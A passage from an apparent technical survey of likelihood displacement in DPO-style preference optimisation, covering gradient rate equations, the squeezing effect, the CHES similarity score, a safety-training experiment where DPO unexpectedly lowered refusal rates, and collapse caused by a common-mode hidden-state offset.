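If the score vectors stayed fixed, the preferred answer in this pair would lose about 0.24 nats of log-likelihood for every nat of margin gained, under any loss with equal weights. IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ would stop at a margin of 5 nats, after the preferred answer had lost 1.2 nats. DPO would keep increasing the margin beyond that point, and at a margin of 50 nats the preferred answer would have lost about 12 nats. So a constraint function can limit displacement only by limiting the margin.

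These rates assume plain gradient descent. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, so parameters with larger steps count for more in the inner products. This can change the sign for a particular pair, but the trade-off between the direct push and the side effect remains.

### What the constraint function changes across pairs

In a batch, every pair's update moves every other pair's likelihoods. If the losses of the pairs are added up, the preferred log-likelihood of pair $i$ changes at

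$$\frac{dz_w^{(i)}}{dt} = \sum_j C_j\; s_w^{(i)}\cdot\left(s_w^{(j)} - s_l^{(j)}\right).$$

Here the constraint functions do affect the sign, because each pair $j$ has its own $C_j$. Suppose a pair's own update contributes $-0.2C_1$ to its preferred log-likelihood and another pair's update contributes $+0.3C_2$. The preferred log-likelihood rises while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are equal. If the other pair separates sooner and $C_2$ drops to half of $C_1$, the preferred log-likelihood starts to fall.

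In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) measured how unevenly DPO weights training pairs by summing each pair's sigmoid factor over the course of training on 1,000 pairs. With GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the top tenth of pairs held 11% of the total after one pass through the data, 32% after 100 passes and 44% after 1,000. The total became concentrated much sooner in larger models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth's share rose from 12% after the first pass to 52% after the third. By then, whether a typical preferred answer gains or loses probability may depend largely on a small group of difficult pairs.

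### A run in which both likelihoods fell

In another run, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF and logged the average log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers. The table starts at the end of the first pass through the data, so it doesn't show any earlier changes.

| Passes through the data | Preferred (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
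| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

On average, the preferred answers lost 61 nats and the rejected ones lost 178, so the gap between them grew by 117. The preferred answers lost about 0.34 nats per pass between passes 1 and 100, and about 0.03 per pass over the remaining 900. Their decline slowed elevenfold but did not reverse, as one would expect if the constraint function fades while the score vectors keep pointing in similar directions.

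The preferred answers lost 0.79 nats for each nat the gap grew in the first period, but only 0.37 in the second. This ratio would stay constant for a single pair with fixed score vectors, so either the score vectors or the balance between pairs changed, and probably both did. The run made a thousand passes over 100 pairs, whereas developers normally train for one pass or a few, so it is better evidence of the drift's direction than of its likely size.

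### The band for the two weights

A loss that avoids displacement has to raise $z_w$, or at least hold it steady, while lowering $z_l$. Setting the two rates to zero gives the limits. For a positive cosine and positive weights, the ratio of the weights must satisfy

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert}.$$

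Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both likelihoods fall, and above it, both rise. In the example, it runs from 1.2 to 1.875. The table gives the rates for several ratios with $d_l$ set to 1.

| $d_w/d_l$ | Rate of $z_w$ | Rate of $z_l$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.40 | −1.29 | both fall |
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 | both fall |
| 1.3 | +0.10 | −0.69 | only the rejected answer falls |
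| 2.5 | +1.30 | +0.75 | both rise |

The upper limit is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one, so the band narrows quickly as the score vectors align. The upper limit is four times the lower one at a cosine of 0.5, but only 1.23 times at 0.9. DPO's ratio is always 1. At a cosine of 0.9, this is inside the band only if the longer score vector is at most about 11% longer than the shorter one. Yuan and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 when training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts. They also found that the rejected answer often had the longer score vector, so DPO's ratio should often fall below the band.

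An anchor term raises the ratio, but it can raise it too far. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, CPO's ratio was often at or above the upper edge of the band, which fits the joint rise they saw in the likelihoods. The best value for the ratio is $\lVert s_l\rVert/\lVert s_w\rVert$, or 1.5 in the example, because it leaves equal room for random variation on either side on a logarithmic scale. Some proposed fixes rebalance the weights towards this value during training.

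SimPO's ratio is $|y_l|/|y_w|$. In the example, the ratio is inside the band when the rejected answer is 1.3 times as long as the preferred one. When the rejected answer is shorter than the preferred one, the ratio is below the band and the preferred answer loses probability. At equal lengths, SimPO has the same ratio as DPO and therefore the same problem.

An answer's score vector is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so longer answers tend to have longer score vectors. Yuan and colleagues rewrite SimPO's condition with each score vector divided by its answer's length, and conclude that SimPO is more lenient than DPO when the answers differ greatly in length.

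How much SimPO's length normalization helps depends on how the tokens' gradients combine. If they all point the same way, the score vector grows in proportion to the answer's length, and SimPO's ratio is exactly in the middle of the band. If their directions are unrelated, the score vector grows only with the square root of the length. A rejected answer four times as long as the preferred one then has a score vector twice as long, which puts the middle of the band at 2. DPO's ratio of 1 is half that, and SimPO's ratio of 4 is twice that. If the cosine between the two score vectors were 0.8, DPO would lower both likelihoods and SimPO would raise both.

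### How the losses behaved on one dataset

Yuan and colleagues compared nine losses on TL;DR and tracked the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers in held-out pairs. With DPO, both likelihoods drifted upward overall on Mistral-7B and downward on Llama-3-8B. The data and the ratio of the weights were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the models.

The losses with an anchor term, including CPO and SLiC-HF, consistently raised the likelihood of the preferred answer. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-likelihood per token of both answers. However, the software library used in these experiments divides IPO's log-likelihoods by length, which the original loss does not do, so this version of IPO has the same ratio of weights as SimPO.

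Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which pulls each log-likelihood towards its own distant target, raised the preferred answers and lowered the rejected ones. In the simplified form that Yuan and colleagues analyse, its ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{b - z_w}{b + z_l},$$

where $b$ is a large constant. Log-likelihoods are negative, so the ratio is above 1. For example, it is 1.35 if $b = 1{,}000$ and both log-likelihoods are −150, which happens to lie inside the band of the worked example. A ratio above 1 makes it easier for the preferred answer to rise and harder for the rejected answer to fall.

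Most of these results match the predictions from the ratios. This is a fairly loose test, though, because the predictions are for one pair at one moment, while the plots show averages over a held-out set after thousands of steps.

### Which tokens cause the entanglement

To explain why two answers of different quality have such similar score vectors, Yuan and colleagues examine the tokens the answers share.

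They begin with answers of one token each. Suppose the model gives $M$ tokens equal probability and training changes only the final matrix, and let $h$ be the list of numbers that the network feeds into that matrix. Then

$$s_w\cdot s_l = -\frac{1}{M}\lVert h\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert s_w\rVert^2 = \lVert s_l\rVert^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The inner product is negative, so DPO raises the probability of the preferred token and lowers that of the rejected one. The two tokens are different options at the same position and share a fixed total probability, so each change helps the other.

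When two longer answers start with the same tokens, those tokens cancel from the DPO update. *TAB-PO* (2026) notes that DPO therefore does nothing directly to raise the probability of a shared token when the model gives it too little. The update from later tokens can still change the opening tokens' probabilities, because the same parameters produce them. Any such change is the same for both answers, so it does not affect the margin and the loss does not correct it.

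Sasaki and Sato report signs of extensive cancellation. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries of a typical DPO gradient vector were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT on the preferred answer. If they used one fixed cut-off for "near zero", some of this difference may come from the factor $\beta$, which scales their DPO vector but not the SFT vector.

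Tokens that the two answers share after the point where they differ have different contexts, so their gradients do not cancel exactly. Suppose the earlier examples, "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7", are now followed by the same closing words, and the right digit has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If we treat the logits at each position as the parameters, as Yuan and colleagues do, the right digit's log-probability rises at a rate of $C(1 - 0.8 + 0.05) = 0.25C$, and the wrong digit's falls at $1.75C$.

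Now suppose that each closing word has a probability of 0.9 after the right digit and 0.6 after the wrong one, with only one alternative in the vocabulary. The strength of the push on a word's logit is one minus the word's probability, so the preferred answer pushes the logit up with strength 0.1 and the rejected answer pushes it down with strength 0.4. If the combined push changes the logits equally in both contexts, the word's log-probability falls at a rate of $0.06C$ in the preferred answer and $0.24C$ in the rejected one. Five such words lower the preferred answer's log-probability at a total rate of $0.30C$, which is more than it gains at the digit, so the correct solution as a whole becomes less likely.

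The calculation assumes that the model is more confident of the closing words after the preferred answer's digit, an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from the paper that introduced DPO-Positive. Real models share parameters between contexts only partly, so the effect per word would usually be weaker. Still, the example shows a less probable token receiving a stronger push, which may explain why rejected answers often have longer score vectors.

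To test the analysis, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In two others, both answers had the same ending after the label, either "sentiment." or "sentiment based on my judgement." The preferred likelihood rose only with single-word answers, and it fell further with the long ending than with the short one. The cosine between the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers was negative for most of the single-word run. It was positive in the other two runs, and higher with the long ending. Within one pair of sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

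In the two datasets with shared endings, the preferred answer's probability fell even though the measured score vectors met the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the calculation, which assumes very small steps, is too rough an approximation. Interaction between pairs is another possible cause, because the same two sentences swap preferred and rejected roles for different tweets. The experiment supports the link between shared tokens and displacement, but it does not confirm the inequality as a precise threshold.

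If shared tokens cause most of the preferred answer's loss of probability, a loss function could treat them differently from the tokens that distinguish the answers. *GAW-PO* (2026), for instance, scores each rejected token by how strongly its gradient aligns with the gradients of preferred answers.

### The 3D-properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains the joint fall differently, through three tendencies of DPO: the likelihood of rejected answers drops drastically, learning degrades into merely suppressing those answers, and probability disperses to answers outside the data.

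Their argument differentiates the loss with respect to the answers' probabilities, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, instead of their log-likelihoods. The ratio of the two derivatives is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_l}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad -\frac{|y_w|\,\pi_w}{|y_l|\,\pi_l} \;\text{ for SimPO}.$$

When the preferred answer's log-probability is 10 nats above the rejected answer's, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is about 22,000 times as large as the derivative for the preferred answer, with the opposite sign. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the derivative for the preferred answer vanishes, while the derivative for the rejected answer grows without limit for any $\beta$ below 1. In SimPO, the derivative for the rejected answer grows without limit when $\beta$ is smaller than the number of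 tokens in that answer. SimPO's $\beta$ is usually 2 to 2.5, so this happens for almost every real answer. Yan and colleagues conclude that training ends up suppressing the rejected answer and loses control of the preferred one.

Most of this imbalance comes from differentiating the loss with respect to probabilities rather than log-likelihoods. The derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ contains a factor of $1/\pi_l$, but a given change in the model's parameters moves $\pi_l$ less when $\pi_l$ is small, and the two effects cancel. In terms of log-likelihoods, the ratio of the rejected answer's weight to the preferred answer's is −1 for DPO and $-|y_w|/|y_l|$ for SimPO, which is $-d_l/d_w$. Both weights shrink towards zero as the rejected answer becomes less likely. Yan and colleagues themselves find, in their appendix, that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale in both answers.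 The same objection applies to the argument in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that the logarithm's curvature amplifies the effect of the rejected answer.

DPO's loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to its two implicit rewards, just as a reward model's loss does with respect to its two rewards. Yan and colleagues show this for reward models and infer that reward models escape the 3D-properties, but a property that DPO shares can't explain the difference. A better reason is that a reward model's scores do not have to sum to one, so the scores of both answers can fall without any other answer's score rising.

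Even so, the two accounts agree on the main points. Yan and colleagues say the preferred answer's likelihood falls with the rejected one's because the two answers often share tokens and patterns, which is the mechanism the inner product measures. Both papers propose changing the relative weights of the two answers. But Yan and colleagues expect both likelihoods to fall, whereas the rate equations also allow both to rise.

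Yan and colleagues illustrate their account with a small network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. In the data, four responses appear as preferred, four appear as rejected and two never appear. The preferred responses became more likely at first, but with repeated training their probability fell while that of the unseen responses rose.

### Does it matter who wrote the answers?

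The source of the answers also affects displacement. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematical problems, using all four pairings of the model's own answers and outside answers. The model's own answers were those GPT-4 judged best (preferred) and worst (rejected) of eight samples. The outside answers were the dataset's solutions (preferred) and samples from a weaker model, Qwen (rejected). The table gives log-likelihoods per token before and after DPO, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks after DPO. That share was 44.5% before DPO.

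| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Preferred, before and after | Rejected, before and after | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | −0.360, −0.363 | −0.363, −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own | −1.431, −1.273 | −0.353, −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen | −0.346, −0.344 | −1.120, −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | −1.284, −1.227 | −1.145, −1.223 | 46.6% |

The preferred answer's likelihood fell only when both answers came from the model itself, and this setting also had the best test results. The same was true of the smaller Baichuan2-13B, although the answers treated as its own came from the 33B model. The fall was only about 0.5 nats over 200 tokens in the larger model, compared with about 10 in the smaller one.

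The KL argument in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* makes a fall unsurprising when the answers come from the starting model, but it does not cover the dataset's solutions. The model initially gave those solutions quite low probability, which tends to mean a long score vector and therefore a strong direct push upward on their probability. Yan and colleagues do not report score vectors for these runs, so this explanation is untested.

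They attribute the better results to the rejected likelihood falling more slowly, and it did fall most slowly when both answers were the model's own. The other combinations fit this explanation less well. With the 13B model, pairs in which both answers came from outside had the second-slowest fall in rejected likelihood but the worst test results. The combinations also differ in the quality and style of the answers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of drift.

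Whether a drop in the preferred answer's likelihood is a problem depends partly on where the answer came from. Yuan and colleagues argue that the likelihood should rise, or at least hold steady, when a stronger model or a skilled person wrote the answer. They think it is less clear what should happen when both answers are samples from a model still in training, because the preferred one may only be the better of two mediocre answers. In that case, the model would ideally move towards answers better than either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no direct way to raise the likelihood of a good answer that is missing from the pairs.

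## Where does the lost probability go?

When both answers in a pair become less likely, other text must become more likely, because the probabilities sum to one. Which text gains depends on the softmax and on how training changes the logits fed into it, and does not affect DPO's loss.

### Why the loss leaves the common level free

Losses such as DPO and IPO depend only on the difference between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, so adding the same number to both leaves the loss unchanged. This number can differ from prompt to prompt, and Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) prove in *ECHO* that no amount of preference data can determine it. That requires a loss term that depends on an answer's own likelihood, such as an anchor term.

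We have to trace the lost probability token by token, because a long answer as a whole has almost none to lose. An answer with a log-likelihood of −120 nats, for example, has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. If it has 200 tokens, the geometric mean of their probabilities is about 0.55. When the log-likelihood falls by 15 nats, that mean drops to 0.51, so at a typical position about 0.04 of the probability has moved to other tokens in the vocabulary.

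### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start with the downward push on its own. Suppose the logits are the only parameters and one step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of token $y$. The logits then change by

$$\Delta a_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta a_i = \eta\, p_i \;\text{ for } i \neq y.$$

The logits of all other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ on a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The last row adds an upward push of the same size on B, as in a DPO pair where B is preferred and C is rejected.

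| Step | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Lower A | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| Lower B | 0.858 | 0.076 | 0.065 |
| Lower C | 0.788 | 0.190 | 0.022 |
| Raise B and lower C | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

The update lowers C's probability by about 0.07, but A's rises by 0.12. The remaining 0.05 or so comes from B, which the update didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

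For very small steps, we can work out exactly which tokens gain. The log-probability of any token $i$ other than $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log p_i}{dt} = p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

In the example, the squares of the probabilities sum to 0.51. Pushing C down also lowers B, because their probabilities add up to $0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335$, which is below 0.51. The sum of squares is never larger than the largest probability, so the most likely token other than $y$ always gains. If $y$ is itself the most likely token, every other token gains.

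The effect is strongest when $y$ is already unlikely and the distribution has one dominant token. If one token has probability 0.9, the squared probabilities sum to at least 0.81, so pushing down a rare token lowers every token except the dominant one. Ren and Sutherland show this with a softmax over 50 classes, in which they pushed down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$. The most likely class gained a lot, while three others that had been fairly likely fell sharply.

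This is a reason to prefer rejected answers sampled from the model itself, since they consist mostly of likely tokens. Rejected answers from another model or a person may contain many tokens to which the policy already gives low probability. DPO's constraint function doesn't account for this because it depends on the margin, which is zero at the start of training even if the reference model gives the rejected answer a tiny probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, similarly concludes that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress the gradient from such easy rejected answers. The problem isn't specific to DPO, since *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that machine unlearning and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, also use gradients that lower the probability of particular outputs.

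However, squeezing alone doesn't explain why the preferred answer falls. In the last row of the table, B rises from 0.245 to 0.488 and A falls. When both tokens are in the same softmax, the upward push on the preferred token cancels the boost to the likeliest token. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes only the final matrix, DPO on a single pair of one-token answers can never lower the preferred token's probability.

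Longer preferred and rejected answers no longer share a softmax after the first token where they differ, so this cancellation stops. Squeezing can then occur in the rejected answer's contexts and affect the preferred answer through shared parameters.

### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked the likelihoods of answers that were not in the training pairs. These included random strings of words, answers to other prompts, and ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers.

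During DPO, the log-likelihoods of all these answers eventually fell. Rephrasings of the preferred answer fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, which suggests that the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one both spread to similar text. To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. In one run, this sum rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes through the data.

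This fits the squeezing account, but the sum rises when a model becomes more confident for any reason. A longer SFT stage before DPO made the other answers lose probability faster during DPO, which is more specific support. The squeezing account predicts this because SFT concentrates probability on fewer tokens and can make the rejected answers less likely.

Ren and Sutherland also tried to reduce squeezing by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely at the start of DPO, so pushing them down should cause less squeezing. With Qwen1.5-1.8B on HH-RLHF, the tracked answers did lose probability more slowly, and the sum for the most likely tokens ended lower than in the standard run. The extra SFT made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of about 47% against the standard model. After four passes of DPO, it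 won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. But the method also doubled the number of answers in the SFT stage, so reduced squeezing may not explain the whole gain.

### Why "No" can lose to "Yes"

In the single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues, each answer is one token long, so squeezing between contexts can't contribute. Each prompt came from the Persona dataset and contained a statement to agree or disagree with. The models first went through one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens. The table adds other models and token pairs to the OLMo-1B result for "Yes" and "No", again averaged over ten prompts. "After" is the lowest probability reached during training.

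| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability, before and after | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99, 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65, 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99, 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

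When the two answers had opposite meanings, the gains again went mainly to variants of the preferred token. When they had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement. They found similar results with IPO and with models that had not gone through SFT. This rules out several earlier explanations as necessary causes, including long answers, conflicts between training examples and SFT.

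A token's logit is the inner product $W_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state that the network feeds into its final matrix and $W_i$ is the token's row in that matrix. DPO widens the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' logits, $(W_w - W_l)\cdot h$, so it moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This also raises the logit of any other token whose row has a positive inner product with $W_w - W_l$.

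Suppose that each token's row in the unembedding matrix has two numbers, one for agreement and one for plainness of style, and that the rows are (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the hidden state moves along their difference, (1, 1). Moving by half of that difference raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never", they end at 0.24, 0.75 and 0.02. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1 nat, as the loss requires, but "No" has become less likely. "No" and "Never" both reject the statement and share most of their meaning, and subtracting the row for "Never" from the row for "No" leaves a direction that favours agreement.

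If training changes both $h$ and the final matrix, the result of Razin and colleagues for a one-token pair is

$$\frac{dz_w}{dt} = C\left[(1 - p_w + p_l)\lVert h\rVert^2 + (W_w - \overline{W})\cdot(W_w - W_l)\right],$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the average row, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The first term comes from changes to the final matrix and is always positive. The second comes from movement of the hidden state and can be negative. The preferred token loses probability when the second term outweighs the first. As in the rate equations for longer answers, the constraint function $C$ multiplies both terms and does not affect the sign.

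This analysis assumes that training can move the hidden state freely. In a real network, training can move it only by changing parameters that all prompts share.

### The CHES score

For answers with many tokens, Razin and colleagues find that the preferred answer's rate of change also depends on inner products between the two answers' hidden states. They turned this into a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

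$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The preferred log-likelihood changes at the rate $C(\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - s_w\cdot s_l)$. CHES has the same form with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of score vectors, so a high CHES score should mean that the preferred answer loses more probability. The exact formula has a coefficient between −2 and 2 on every pair of positions. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, so CHES sets them all to 1. Computing CHES takes one run of the model over the data and no gradients.

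To test the score, they picked sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained models on each set separately. In every model, ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred answers gained probability after training on low-scoring sets and lost a lot of it after training on high-scoring ones. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with IPO.

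Two simpler measures failed the same test: the inner product of the answers' last hidden states, and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other. Training on almost every set selected with these measures made the preferred answers more likely on average. A filter that removes pairs with few differing tokens may therefore miss the pairs that cause most displacement in general chat data, although near-identical pairs can still cause displacement in mathematics.

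The score also depends on length. Hidden states from different answers usually have positive inner products, so a longer rejected answer tends to increase the first term. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, the score would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$, which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Filtering by the raw score would thus tend to keep pairs with longer preferred answers and could teach the model to write longer answers. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected score in their filtering experiment.

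### Safety training that lowered refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and sampled two answers to each from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. They trained with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

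The models refused less often after training. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. The normal trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not readily explain this, because the data rewarded only refusal.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal and raise that of another, much as it did with "Never" and "No". The preferred refusals lost probability, and some of it went to answers that complied with the request. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high CHES scores. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also lowered refusal rates.

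Conflicts between prompts may have added to the problem. In the one-token analysis, a preferred token loses probability if it is also the rejected answer to another prompt with a similar hidden state. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases, so a sentence preferred for one prompt could easily have been rejected for another.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates further.

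It is unclear how much of this success is due to the score itself. The filtered data mostly contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, so it also shows the intended preference more directly. Keeping only the pairs with one answer of each kind might work nearly as well. That would be easy for refusals, where a judge can sort the answers into two kinds, but harder for general chat data.

### A shift shared by both answers

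Li and colleagues trace a more extreme failure to the hidden state. Unlike standard DPO, their main objective ranks a list of answers by average log-likelihood per token and has no reference model. With two answers, it is SimPO's loss with $\gamma = 0$. The main experiments use a $\beta$ of about 0.12, far below SimPO's usual 2 to 2.5. They trained on either UltraFeedback or 5,383 lists for a driving agent, each with four answers ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be.

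After learning to rank the driving answers, Llama-2-7B gave the best answer the highest score on 99.5% of new lists. But 96% of the samples it generated were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated the fragment "textt". This token had been among the least likely in the vocabulary, yet it gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training some for up to six times as long. Fourteen of them collapsed. In 12 of these, most of the lost probability went to a single token, while the other two mostly cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Llama-3.2-3B was the clearest exception. The log-likelihood of its rejected answers fell by over 30 nats per token, but its samples stayed nearly as fluent as before, so a large fall in likelihood does not always ruin a model's output.

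To find the cause, they subtracted the base model's hidden state from the trained model's at every position in a set of rejected answers. The average of these differences, called the common-mode offset, was much the same across positions and prompts, and for both preferred and rejected answers.

Suppose the offset raises one token's logit by 40 nats everywhere, and that this token started 25 nats below the likeliest one. It ends up 15 nats ahead and takes nearly all the probability. The log-probability of every other token falls by about 15 nats in both answers, so the per-token gap between the answers hardly changes.

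Li and colleagues measured this effect by adding each trained offset to the base model's hidden states and scoring 200 held-out lists. The table shows changes in nats per token.

| Model | Data and loss | Preferred | Rejected | Average size of the change in their gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | driving, ranking of four | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, per-token ranking | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
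| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback, per-token ranking | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback, per-token ranking | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, SimPO | −0.23 | −0.26 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, DPO | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.03 |

The first four models collapsed and the last two did not. In the collapsed models, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. These figures are for the offset alone, and the full effect of training can be smaller. In the driving run, the offset alone would have lowered the preferred answers' score by 65 nats per token, but training lowered it by only 21 because the part of the hidden-state change that differed between positions partly cancelled the offset.

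A shared shift in the hidden state does not change both scores by exactly the same amount, so the invariance is only approximate. Li and colleagues show that, to first order, the loss responds only to the part of the shift along one direction, the difference between the two answers' average gradients with respect to the hidden state. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and in the four collapsed models the cosine between the offset and that direction was at most 0.16. The loss therefore had little effect on the offset's growth.

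### Does the offset cause the collapse?

Li and colleagues tested this in four ways. They first split the change in the hidden state into the offset and the remainder. Adding only the offset to the base model made the collapse token the most likely token at nearly every position of the rejected answers, while adding only the remainder rarely did.

They then removed the offset from the rejected side of the loss during training by subtracting it from the hidden states and treating it as a constant, so lowering the rejected scores through a shared shift no longer reduced the loss. In the main Llama-2 run, the offset still grew but no longer favoured any particular token, and no collapse occurred.

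In the third test, they added a trained offset to an untrained copy of the base model. The model then produced the collapse token on every held-out prompt, but random directions of the same length did not have this effect. When they removed the part of the offset that favoured the collapse token, the model collapsed onto another token.

Finally, they subtracted half of the offset's effect from a collapsed model's logits as it generated text. The share of degenerate outputs fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts, and the preferred answers regained 8.7 nats of log-probability per token. The repaired model wrote normally but did not use the required answer format, which it had never learned.

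Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse in the models examined, but they provide less evidence about why the offset grows. Ordinary SFT on the preferred driving answers also produced a large offset shared by both answers, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss seems to steer and enlarge a shift that fine-tuning already produces.

Extra loss terms can control where the lost probability goes. Li and colleagues prevented collapse in four models by hiding the offset and penalising its size or its effect on the logits. They trained three of these models for three times the usual length. With an anchor term alone, 71% of the lost probability in Llama-2 still went to one rare token.

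### How long each loss keeps pushing

A token becomes the most likely one at a position only if the offset raises its logit by more than the top token's lead in the base model. Li and colleagues call the ratio of this increase to that lead the dose. In 510 snapshots from their training runs, no token with a median dose below 1 became the most likely one at most positions.

To compare losses, they define a loss's demand as the per-token gap at which its push has fallen to about 1% of its strength at zero. For a sigmoid, this happens when its argument reaches about 5 in size, so the demand is

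$$\frac{5}{\beta} \;\text{for per-token ranking}, \qquad \frac{5+\gamma}{\beta} \;\text{for SimPO}, \qquad \frac{5}{\beta n} \;\text{for DPO},$$

where $n$ is the length of the answer. Demand is thus the stopping point of the constraint function in nats per token. For DPO, it measures the change from the reference model's gap. With an average length of 182 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's demand is about 0.3 nats per token. SimPO's is 2.4 with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the main ranking loss has a demand of 42.

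The table shows results on UltraFeedback. Standard training is three passes through the data, and long training is nine. The last column is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Training | Demand | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | standard | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
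| The same with a reference model | standard | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
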